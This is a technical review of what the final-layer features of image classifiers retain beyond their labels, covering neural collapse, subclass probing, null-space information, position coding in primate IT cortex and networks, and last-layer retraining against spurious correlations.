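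3. Self-duality. The head's weights line up with the class means: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
4. Nearest class mean. The head's choice, argmax over c of (w_c·h + b_c), comes to agree with argmin over c of ‖h − μ_c‖, which simply picks the closest class mean. Here w_c is row c of W and b_c is the bias for that class.

### What exact collapse would rule out

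Suppose that the first and third properties hold exactly. A training example of class c then has features h = μ_c, and M = kWᵀ with k = ‖M‖/‖W‖. So

h − μ_G = μ_c − μ_G = k·w_c

Each centred feature vector is a multiple of one row of W, so it lies in the head's row space. If P is the projector onto that row space, then (I − P)(h − μ_G) = 0. The uncentred features can still have a null-space part, (I − P)μ_G, but it is the same for every example, so it carries no information.

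Two training images of the same class would have identical features, so any probe would have to make the same prediction for both. The mutual information on the training set would satisfy I(n; h) = I(n; y) for any nuisance variable n, so a probe could do no better than a guess based on the label alone.

There is a useful intermediate case, in which the head's weights have lined up with the class means but the features still scatter. The class means then contribute nothing to the null space beyond the constant, and

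(I − P)(h − μ_G) = (I − P)(h − μ_c)

All variation in the null space is then variation within a class, and how much information the null space can hold depends on how much within-class variation remains after training.

Papyan and colleagues helped explain why training pushes in this direction. They proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the head is the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still separate every pair of classes by a fixed amount. Weights outside the span of the class means would enlarge the head without improving any margin, so this classifier has none.

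A similar argument applies to the features. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) describes the *unconstrained features model*, which most theoretical work on collapse uses. It treats the features of each training example as numbers that the optimiser can set freely, with a penalty on their size. A null-space component would add to the penalty without changing any score, so the best solution has none. But a real encoder has to compute the features of every example from its image with one shared set of weights, so it can't set them one example at a time. The model also doesn't include the images, so it can't predict which differences between them the features will keep.

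### How far real networks collapse

Tirer and colleagues note that in every published experiment the measures of collapse level off above zero, at a value that depends on the data, the architecture and the training settings. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), Parker, Onal and colleagues found no significant fall in within-class variability for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The choice of optimiser also affects collapse, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

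These results all concern training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether test examples collapse too. They defined strong test collapse as every test example landing on the point for its correct class, and weak test collapse as every test example landing on one of the C points, possibly the wrong one. Strong collapse is hardly possible, because the definition covers training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to produce features that determine the best possible answer for every new image. Hui and colleagues found neither kind in any combination of dataset and network they tried, even when the training features had collapsed.

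Training and test collapse can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became less scattered, but the training features became more scattered. They stopped each run at a fixed training loss, and they expect that the training scatter would eventually vanish for every training set size. They also dispute Galanti and colleagues' earlier claim that collapse extends to test images, arguing that the claim doesn't show collapse for a fixed, finite training set.

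The test features matter for most probing experiments, since these report accuracy on held-out data. Perfect collapse on the training set would not prevent a nuisance variable from being readable from the features of new images. But it would make a probe hard to train on the encoder's own training images, because the features within each class would be identical.

The usual measure of variability collapse also has a blind spot. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review, gives it as

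tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The pseudoinverse Σ_B⁺ is zero along every direction in which the class means do not differ, so scatter in those directions counts for nothing. Once the head's weights have lined up with the class means, those directions are exactly the head's null space. The measure can therefore reach zero while the null space is full of information.

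This happens in the two-feature example with features y + n and y − n, where n is independent of the label y. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the scatter around them, (n, −n), is perpendicular to the line through the means. So tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) = 0, and the features count as perfectly collapsed even though a linear probe recovers n every time. Tirer and colleagues prefer the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which counts scatter in all directions and equals 1 here. Hui and colleagues use an equivalent ratio, and the training features of many networks came close to collapse by that measure too. It is therefore worth checking which measure a paper uses, but collapse is not just an artifact of ignoring perpendicular scatter.

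### Finding ten classes in a network trained on five

Hui and colleagues point out an easily checked consequence of test collapse. Suppose we train a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) with the ten classes merged into two. If all features collapsed to two points, a probe for the original ten classes could get at most one class right at each point, so its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

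Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, ran an experiment of this kind with five merged classes, for which the ceiling is 50%. They merged classes whose index numbers have the same remainder when divided by five, pairing airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 only on these five labels, not the original ten, and its training features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures.

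Yang and colleagues looked for the original classes in three ways. They first computed the average squared distance between the features of each pair of original classes. Images of the same original class drew together earlier in training, and at the end they were still closer to each other than to their partner class. Under full collapse, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane.

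In a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near, each merged class split into two visible groups that matched the original classes. The groups were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. The plot doesn't show how large the gap is in the original space, so it is better evidence that the classes are distinguishable than that they are far apart.

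The third test put a number on it:

1. Within each merged class, reduce the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method. This gives ten reconstructed labels without using any of the original ones.
2. Train a linear probe on the full features to predict the reconstructed labels.
3. Apply the probe to the CIFAR-10 test set, match clusters to original classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy, and report that accuracy.

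The probe classified more than 93% of test images correctly. The same architecture does about as well when trained on all ten labels, as does a probe trained on the true labels instead of the reconstructed ones. Choosing the best matching of clusters to classes on the test set can hardly matter here, because there are only two ways to match the clusters within each merged class, and the wrong one would misclassify nearly a fifth of the test images. The procedure does require specifying that each merged class contains two original ones.

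The coarse labels account for at most 50 of those 93 points. The rest must come from differences between images with the same training label, and the training task did not directly reward keeping those differences in the last layer.

### When the finer classes survive

Merging the classes at random instead of by index number gave the same pattern, and so did using a DenseNet-121. Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The features first formed ten groups, one for each real class, and only later separated according to the 20 labels. Traces of the ten groups remained at the end of training.

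VGG networks were an exception. Their features showed no sign of the original classes within a merged class, even early in training, and Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this. Hui and colleagues, however, found that VGG networks on CIFAR-10 kept a noticeable amount of within-class scatter. The two groups used different versions of VGG and different labels, so the comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that a network can keep plenty of variation within a class that isn't organised by subclass.

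What the last layer keeps also depends on which classes are merged. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five related classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on those groups separated only some of the classes within them. In one group of vehicles, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, it mixed crabs with lobsters. Classes were separated much more clearly when the groups of five were chosen at random.

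The 93% therefore probably comes from a favourable case. If a network must group cats with ships and dogs with airplanes, it presumably has to recognise cats and ships separately first. It has less need to distinguish cats from dogs when the task is to sort animals from vehicles. Most nuisance variables are more like this second case, since images of the same class that differ in lighting or position have much in common.

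Yang and colleagues explain the result by the order in which training shapes the features. The features first group by the natural similarity of the images, and the labels then pull the groups together without quite merging them. They proved a simplified version for a network with one hidden layer and data from four well-separated clusters, two for each label. After a certain number of training steps, the hidden features of two examples from the same cluster are much closer than those of two examples from different clusters with the same label, because each hidden unit now responds more to the cluster centres than to the noise in individual examples. The theorem assumes very high-dimensional inputs and few examples, and it covers a stage at which the hidden units' responses are still small. It therefore explains how the structure arises better than it explains why the structure survives hundreds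 of further passes through the data at zero training error.

### Why small differences stay readable

A probe for subclasses can work even when collapse is nearly complete. Measures of collapse compare the scatter within classes to the distance between classes, while the probe depends on the gap between subclasses relative to the noise around each of them.

Let a class contain two equally common subclasses, s = +1 and s = −1, and suppose that its features vary along a single direction u:

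h = μ_c + (εs + σz)u

where z is standard Gaussian noise, ε is half the gap between the subclasses and σ is the size of the noise. The variance within the class is ε² + σ². The best linear probe for s is wrong with probability Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If the class means are at distance 1 from the global mean, ε is 0.01 and σ is 0.002, then the within-class variance is about a ten-thousandth of the between-class variance, and the probe makes fewer than one error in a million. Dividing both ε and σ by ten makes the collapse look a hundred times more complete and leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged. The information disappears only if ε falls faster than σ, or if both reach exactly zero.

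A probe needs large weights to detect a tiny difference in the features, but many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe may miss a property that the features store on a small scale, so it is worth rescaling the features before fitting.

It also matters whether the small differences lie in the row space or the null space. Yang and colleagues did not separate the two, so the original classes might be readable in either. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and a five-class head uses at most five directions in that space. Their measure of collapse ignores scatter perpendicular to the class means, but their distance comparison covers all directions, and by that measure the merged classes had also moved closer together.

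### Collapse and transfer to new tasks

If collapse removes distinctions within classes, a collapsed network should be a worse starting point for a task that needs those distinctions. Hui and colleagues tested this by training networks on classes merged into two groups, saving copies during training, and then retraining each copy on the separate classes. One network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even before learning all ten digits, and the other sorted photographs into animals and objects before learning eight classes. In both, copies whose training features had collapsed more did worse on the finer task.

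This is suggestive, but more collapsed copies have generally trained for longer, and other things change with training time. Hui and colleagues also retrained the entire network, after finding that a linear probe on frozen features did much worse. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, got 93% with a linear probe. The merged classes may partly explain the difference, since "animals" and "objects" are natural groups, unlike "cat or ship".

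More recent work finds that whether collapse hurts transfer depends on the new task. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that studies from 2021 and 2022 reported a trade-off between the two when the new task divides the old classes more finely. The same paper finds that collapse in the last layer is compatible with strong transfer in the more common test, where a network trains on a large dataset and moves to smaller ones with different classes. It cites a 2025 method that enforces collapse in the classification layer while controlling how much occurs in intermediate layers.

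Intermediate layers tend to be less collapsed than the last layer. Parker and colleagues found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones, although most of the reduction in within-class scatter occurred in the shallower layers. An earlier layer may therefore be better for finding distinctions that the labels don't capture.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) drops the requirement that features collapse in every direction. For networks that learn without labels, it requires only that features vary little along the directions that matter for a decision, and it uses this to predict how well a classifier will do with a few labelled examples. Features can meet that condition and still vary freely in every other direction, as in the two-feature example.

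### The unread part of a contrastive network

In *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) measured directly what the null space of a trained layer holds. They studied contrastive learning, which uses no class labels. The network receives two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to produce similar outputs for them and different outputs for other images. The loss applies to the output of a final layer called the projection head. Researchers discard this layer after training and keep the encoder's features for later tasks.

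Gupta and colleagues used a projection head that is a single matrix and split the features into two parts, one in the matrix's row space and one in its null space. They trained linear classifiers to predict image classes from each part, from the full features and from the head's output. The full features did best on all four datasets. The null-space part did better than the head's output on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. On ImageNet it did worse, but still far better than guessing.

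So the directions that the loss did not depend on held a great deal of information about the class. On the three smaller datasets, though, the comparison with the projection head's output favors the null space. The encoder had 2,048 features and the head had 128 outputs, so the null space had at least 1,920 dimensions, which gave a linear classifier many more dimensions to use. A random selection of 128 null-space directions would have been a fairer comparison. On ImageNet the head had as many outputs as inputs, so it had a null space only if the learned matrix was rank-deficient.

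A projection head also differs from a classifier head in that it learns to ignore differences between versions of the same image, rather than between all images of a class. The results show that an encoder can retain useful information that the head removes before the loss is computed, but they don't show that a classifier's encoder does so to the same degree.

Gupta and colleagues think that the projection head protects the encoder's features, because the loss can remove information from the head's output without removing it from the encoder's. Their results fit this idea. On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier on the encoder's features reached 54.8% when the encoder was trained without a head, 68.0% with a trained, nonlinear head, and 63.3% with a head whose random weights were fixed. Most of the benefit therefore did not require training the head.

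### Fixed random directions in the null space

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk studied the final layers of networks trained on labelled tasks. A learned probe that is fitted afresh at each stage of training adapts to the features, so a rise in its accuracy partly reflects the fitting. To avoid this, they used fixed random directions, which they call *passive probes*. For each direction a, a raw probe records the number a·h for every input. A strict probe first removes the row space of the final head from both a and h, rescales both to length one, and then takes their product. Its value therefore doesn't depend on the part of h that the finished head uses or, because of the rescaling, on how small the null-space part has become.

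They asked how well these numbers track *eventual difficulty*, the fully trained network's error on each test example. They used 256 directions for each network and trained five networks, from different random starts, on each of three tasks. The tasks were surface-normal estimation (the surface-direction task mentioned earlier), inpainting (filling in the missing centre of a CIFAR-100 image), and ordinary CIFAR-100 classification.

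The table gives R² before and after training. R² is the share of the variation in difficulty that one probe's output predicts on test data. A negative value means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. The last column is for a linear probe trained at each stage on the full features.

| Task | Features | Null-space dimensions (at least) | Raw probes | Strict probes | Learned probe |
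|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | 128 | 125 | 0.028 → 0.064 | 0.017 → 0.052 | 0.097 → 0.190 |
| Inpainting | 192 | 144 | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.001 → 0.010 | 0.064 → 0.201 |
| Classification | 192 | 92 | −0.001 → 0.000 | −0.001 → −0.001 | 0.005 → 0.189 |

In the two regression tasks, where the network predicts quantities, difficulty became easier to predict from the null space during training. The increase was several times larger than its standard deviation across the five networks. Classification showed no such increase, although the network's accuracy rose from 1% to 71%. Even in the regression tasks the effects are small. After training, a strict probe predicts about 5% of the variation in difficulty for surface normals and 1% for inpainting. For surface normals, about a third of that 5% was already predictable before training.

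Random directions should give small values. If a null space had 92 equally varied dimensions and difficulty lay exactly along one of them, the squared correlation with a random direction would average 1/92, or about 0.011. The classification result therefore doesn't show that the null space lacks information about difficulty. The learned probe shows that the features as a whole came to contain a good deal of this information, but because the probe also had access to the row space, its result doesn't show where the information is.

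Chandrasekhar and Melnyk suggest a possible reason for the contrast. A network can minimise squared error by predicting the average outcome, without representing how uncertain that outcome is. Because a classifier's probabilities have to reflect uncertainty, information about difficulty may end up in the directions that the head uses. The experiments don't test this explanation. Inpainting and classification are easier to compare because they used the same images and nearly the same architecture, but they differed in the number of outputs, the length of training and how the training images were altered.

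Eventual difficulty is also not a nuisance variable, because it is calculated from the correct answer and the network's own error, which ties it to the task by definition. A null space that reflects difficulty may contain no information about an object's position or the scanner that took an image, so those properties need their own probes.

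## Position, size and pose in networks and brains that recognise objects

An object's position, its size in the image and its pose (the angle from which we see it) can all change without changing what the object is, so they are nuisance variables for any system that recognises objects. In the brain, recognition depends on the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons further along the stream respond to larger parts of the visual field, and their responses depend less on where an object is. *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (Yamins, 2017) describes the prediction that seemed to follow: as the stream gets better at identifying objects, it should get worse at locating them. Position would then have to come from earlier areas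 or from a separate pathway, the dorsal stream. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier, since it is trained to give the same answer wherever the object is.

### Reading position from the inferior temporal cortex

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, tested this prediction with 5,760 pictures of 64 objects from eight categories, such as animals, boats and chairs. They chose each object's position, size and pose at random and placed the object on a random photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. Electrode arrays recorded from about 300 sites in V4 and IT in macaques. The monkeys had no task, and kept their eyes on a central spot while the pictures appeared (*Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*). For each picture and site, the researchers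 counted nerve impulses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared and averaged the counts over 25 to 50 showings.

The rest of the procedure is ordinary probing. The responses of all the sites to one picture form a vector, like a network's features. The researchers trained linear classifiers and regressions, which neuroscientists call decoders, on these vectors. They did the same with the raw pixels and with the output of a simple computer model of V1, because they had recorded only from V4 and IT.

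Besides category and identity, the researchers decoded 14 properties that they call *category-orthogonal*, including position, width, height, perimeter, aspect ratio and rotation about three axes. For all 14, decoders did better on IT than on V4 or the V1 model. The evidence is clearest for position, size and pose, which the researchers set at random. Perimeter and aspect ratio depend on the object's shape, so a decoder could partly predict them from the object's identity, just as a probe can predict a nuisance variable from a correlated label.

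The order reversed for simple images. When the image was a grating (a striped patch) on a plain grey background, the V1 model predicted position and orientation better than V4 or IT did. On a grey background, almost any local response indicates where the patch is. A photograph has edges everywhere, so locating an object requires separating it from its surroundings, which is presumably a large part of recognising it. IT therefore makes position easier for a linear decoder to read in cluttered scenes.

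People estimated the same properties, and their pattern of accuracy across properties resembled IT's more than V4's. Hong (2015), in *Neural mechanisms underlying core visual perception of objects*, likewise found that weighted sums of IT responses predicted how people did on hundreds of visual tasks. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that IT matches human accuracy is less secure. Decoding accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, and the comparison extends to 10,000 sites, far more than they recorded. The decoder also used responses averaged over dozens of showings, which are cleaner than those a brain gets from a single glance.

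### What training for recognition does to position

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer convolutional network that they trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Position, size and rotation became easier to read at each successive layer, and the last hidden layer gave the best results on every task. Position also became easier to read as training progressed, even though the training labels didn't include it. The network covers the whole image, which helps to address a concern that the small sample of V4 neurons in the monkey data, with their narrow fields of view, might have missed part of the picture.

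More recently, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, trained three monkeys to tell eight objects apart in cluttered scenes, rewarding them only for choosing the right object. They then recorded from IT while these monkeys and three untrained ones passively viewed new pictures. Linear decoders read horizontal position 21% better from the trained group, vertical position 20% better and object size 50% better. Decoding of rotation did not differ reliably between the groups.

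So learning to recognise the objects did not reduce the information about position or size in IT. However, the comparison is between different monkeys, with only three in each group, and the confidence intervals come from resampling recording sites, so they capture little of the variation between monkeys. Simulations give the result some extra support. Sörensen and colleagues trained about 200 network models on the task, and the models that best reproduced the object-related differences in IT also best predicted the gains for position and size.

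### Invariance and factorization

A population of neurons with large receptive fields (the regions of the visual field to which they respond) can still encode position precisely. If the fields have width σ and cover the visual field evenly, the number of neurons that respond to a given point is proportional to σ². The information each neuron gives about small shifts is proportional to 1/σ², because wider fields make its response change more gradually, so the total information doesn't depend on σ. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* (2017) cites theoretical work with this result, and reports that brain scans of people watching a moving ball predicted its position about as accurately from high-level visual areas as from low-level ones.

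That explains how the features can retain position, but the system's answer still must not depend on it. One solution is invariance, in which the features hardly change when the object moves, with complete neural collapse as the extreme case. The other is *factorization*, in which position changes the features along different directions from identity, so a head can read out identity without being affected by position. The two-feature example with y + n and y − n is perfectly factorized but not at all invariant to n.

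Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, turned this into a measurement. They vary one property, such as pose, and find the variance b that it produces in the features. They then find a, the part of that variance that lies in the directions where other properties have most of their effect:

factorization = 1 − a/b

Invariance compares the total variance from the property with the variance from everything else, regardless of direction.

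Suppose identity moves the features along one direction and position moves them along another, at an angle θ to the first. Then a/b = cos²θ, and factorization is sin²θ. A readout of identity that ignores position must use weights perpendicular to the position direction, so it picks up only a fraction sin θ of the movement due to identity. It loses nothing at 90 degrees but half the signal at 30 degrees, while the noise stays the same. At 30 degrees, identity is still linearly separable but harder to read reliably. In a simulation by Lindsey and Issa, this kind of overlap mainly hurt classifiers that had few training examples.

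Neurons can produce this arrangement even if individual cells respond to both identity and position. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* (2025) explains that if tuning for two features is independent across neurons, changing one feature should shift the population's response at right angles to the shift caused by changing the other.

In existing macaque recordings, Lindsey and Issa found that factorization of identity from other properties increased from V4 to IT. To test whether this factorization mattered, they rotated the data so that differences between objects overlapped more with the variation within each object. The rotation preserved firing rates, covariance and invariance but sharply reduced identity decoding accuracy. Invariance alone therefore can't explain how well a linear decoder identifies objects from these neurons.

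Lindsey and Issa also tested many networks on 4,000 images that varied lighting, background, camera viewpoint or object pose one at a time. In the last layers, trained networks factorized all four properties more than an untrained ResNet-50 did. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced it for pose and viewpoint. Across 12 sets of brain and behavioural data from monkeys and humans, networks with more factorization tended to match the data better. Invariance to pose and viewpoint didn't predict a better match. These are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways, although factorization still improved predictions of the match after accounting for classification accuracy.

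Factorization also doesn't involve the head's weights, so it can't show whether a particular classifier ignores pose.

### Studies in which identity gains on everything else

Other work finds that nuisance information becomes weaker relative to identity or category at later stages of processing. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2020) compared how strongly areas of the human brain encode identity and four other features, including position and size, and found that identity becomes relatively stronger along the ventral stream. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in four image networks. They used 54 pictures in which shape and category were unrelated, and measured how well the similarities between a layer's responses matched people's judgements of similarity in shape and in category.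 The match with shape rose through the networks and then fell near the end, while the match with category peaked at the last layer.

Even the raw class scores still correlated with shape, at 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.24 to 0.37 for category. But shape is a poor example of a nuisance variable, because a network can use it to tell most of its classes apart.

The choice of measure could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose that from one stage to the next the spread due to position doubles, the spread due to identity grows sixfold, and the noise stays constant. Position is then easier to decode, but its spread relative to that of identity has fallen to a third of what it was. Both trends appear in macaques, where Hong and colleagues found position easier to read in IT than in V4, and Lindsey and Issa found IT more invariant to non-identity properties.

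The stimuli matter too, since replacing cluttered scenes with gratings was enough to put the V1 model ahead of IT. Species differences seem less important. The moving-ball study found plenty of position information in high-level areas of the human brain, and the monkey data also show identity information increasing relative to information about other properties. But the human studies used brain scans and Hong and colleagues used electrodes, so nobody has isolated the effect of species. Doing so would require taking both measures in both species, with the same images and recording method.

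One disagreement between brains and networks is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that tolerance to transformations rises along the human ventral stream but falls from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. Tolerance here includes whether objects keep the same relations to one another when they all change position or size. If a change of position shifted every object's features by the same amount and in the same direction, those relations would not change, so in the networks' higher layers the effect of a transformation must depend partly on the object. A linear probe can still decode position or size if the effects on different objects have enough in common.

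### Orientation in the inferior temporal cortex

Orientation is a demanding test of the idea that later stages keep simple properties, because V1 already represents it precisely and some theories of efficient coding imply that IT shouldn't represent it again. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques full-field gratings tilted at either 45 or 135 degrees. They scanned the monkeys' brains with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each brain area, they trained a linear classifier to identify the orientation from the pattern of voxels, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

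| Area | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO (posterior IT) | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE (anterior IT) | 59.9% | 59.4% |

All of these accuracies were significantly above chance except the one for V3 in monkey R. In three control areas outside the ventral stream, accuracy was not significantly above chance in either monkey. This is fairly good evidence that IT encodes orientation even when there is no object in view. The accuracies are modest, however, and "re-emergence" describes only monkey R well, where accuracy dipped in the middle areas and recovered in TEO. In monkey P, accuracy stayed high through V4 and then dropped.

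The spatial evidence for re-emergence is stronger. In monkey R, voxels that distinguished the orientations formed 32 clusters in V1 and V2, 13 larger ones in V3 and V4, and 18 smaller ones in IT. The counts for monkey P were 23, 10 and 13. Within IT, orientation differences were largest in voxels that responded to faces, bodies and objects, rather than to only one or two of these. Those voxels also correlated more strongly with earlier visual areas while the screen was blank. Karami and colleagues propose that they are "hubs" that receive visual information from earlier areas and distribute it within IT.

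They looked for a parallel in ImageNet networks that score well on a benchmark of similarity to the primate visual system. In the penultimate layer, the average difference between a unit's responses to the two gratings was 0.14 for units that responded to one of the three categories, 0.16 for two and 0.18 for all three. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. Response strength may explain part of the increase, since a unit that responds strongly to everything will tend to show a larger absolute difference between any two images. The lack of a similar pattern in the monkeys' V4 counts somewhat against that explanation.

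The network comparison shows that the penultimate features still distinguish orientations, but it doesn't show that orientation faded in earlier layers and then returned. A linear probe for orientation at every layer would test that directly.

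## Retraining the last layer to recover features it had ignored

A head can also give too little weight to the property that defines the task. This can happen when a nuisance variable predicts the label in most of the training data, as the extra pixel did in shiftMNIST. *Core features* are tied to the label by the task itself, while *spurious features* only correlate with it in the training data.

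The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The two groups with matching backgrounds have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two with mismatched backgrounds have 184 and 56. A network that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every mismatched one. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

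### Bird features in a network that follows the background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the proportion of birds shown on matching backgrounds. They started from ImageNet weights, as most work on this dataset does. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

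| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

These networks still had their original heads, so those heads did use the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a whole image is roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network predicts "landbird", although it would have classified the same bird correctly on a grey background. The bird features are therefore in the head's row space, but the background outweighs them.

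When the researchers reversed the task and trained networks to name the background, the bird became the misleading feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds with no bird. A general bias towards backgrounds therefore doesn't explain the earlier result.

Removing a spurious feature is an imperfect test, because the blank area can itself push the score towards one class. The researchers therefore also trained probes, using images that showed an easy handwritten digit (0 or 1) above a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear probe recovered the label nearly as well as a network trained on the harder pictures alone. When the digit always agreed, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a probe still did well for two of the three kinds of harder picture.

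A control experiment makes that last result less impressive. Probes on an encoder trained only on the digits 0 and 1 reached 92.5% accuracy for handwritten 7s and 9s, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The encoder trained with perfect correlation clearly beat this baseline only for the 7s and 9s, at 99%. General-purpose image features can therefore explain its success with clothes, even if the network never learned about clothes.

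### The retraining procedure

If the encoder holds the core features, a new head should be able to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the head, freeze the encoder and compute the features of held-out images whose groups are known.
3. Balance the groups by keeping every image in the smallest one and drawing an equally large random sample from each of the others.
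4. Standardise the features and fit a logistic regression to predict the original label. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random samples and average the weights.

This is the usual probing recipe, except that the probe predicts the task's own label and then replaces the head.

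Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on four datasets, including CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity is blond, and the spurious feature is gender (blond men are 1% of the data). In MultiNLI, the label is how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the label is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

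| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. The spurious feature helps prediction on that data, so a head that relies on it less will usually lose some average accuracy.

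For comparison, *group DRO* trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, and it needs group labels for all the training data. Its worst-group accuracies were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%, so retraining only the head did about as well on every dataset except MultiNLI.

The balanced data couldn't have produced these results without the encoder. When the researchers trained every layer from scratch on the same data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

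It is less clear that the encoder learned the core features from the correlated data. On Waterbirds, an encoder trained only on ImageNet already reached 88.7% with a new head, while one trained from scratch on Waterbirds alone reached 53.9%. CelebA provides better evidence that an encoder can learn core features from correlated data. ImageNet training alone gave 73.1% there, while an encoder trained from scratch on CelebA alone reached 85.0% with a new head, up from 39.8% with its original one. That encoder must have learned about hair colour from data in which gender strongly predicted it.

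### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the heads of networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody had deliberately added the correlations. For a task with nine broad classes, a head fitted to ordinary photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds. Fitting the head to images with shuffled backgrounds raised both accuracies. When they added ordinary photographs to the head's training images, accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly fell.

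A preference for texture was harder to correct. *Shape bias* is how often a network classifies by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Fitting a new head to stylised images, which keep the shapes but not the original textures, raised it to 34.0% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the stylised images raised shape bias to 81.4%. The new head achieved only about a fifth of that gain, so most of the preference for texture seems to come from the encoder, or at least from how easily a linear head can use its shape features.

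### Encoders trained to protect the smallest groups

If low worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks comes mainly from the last layer, methods such as group DRO may work mostly by producing a better last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this by applying the same last-layer retraining to encoders from several training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. With retrained last layers, the ordinary encoder reached 91.1% and the group DRO encoder 90%.

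On each of six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the last layers of both were retrained. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks on most of the datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

After ordinary training on Waterbirds, a linear probe could also predict the background from the encoder's features, with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. The encoder therefore held information about both the bird and the background, and the classifier's accuracy depended on how the head weighted them.

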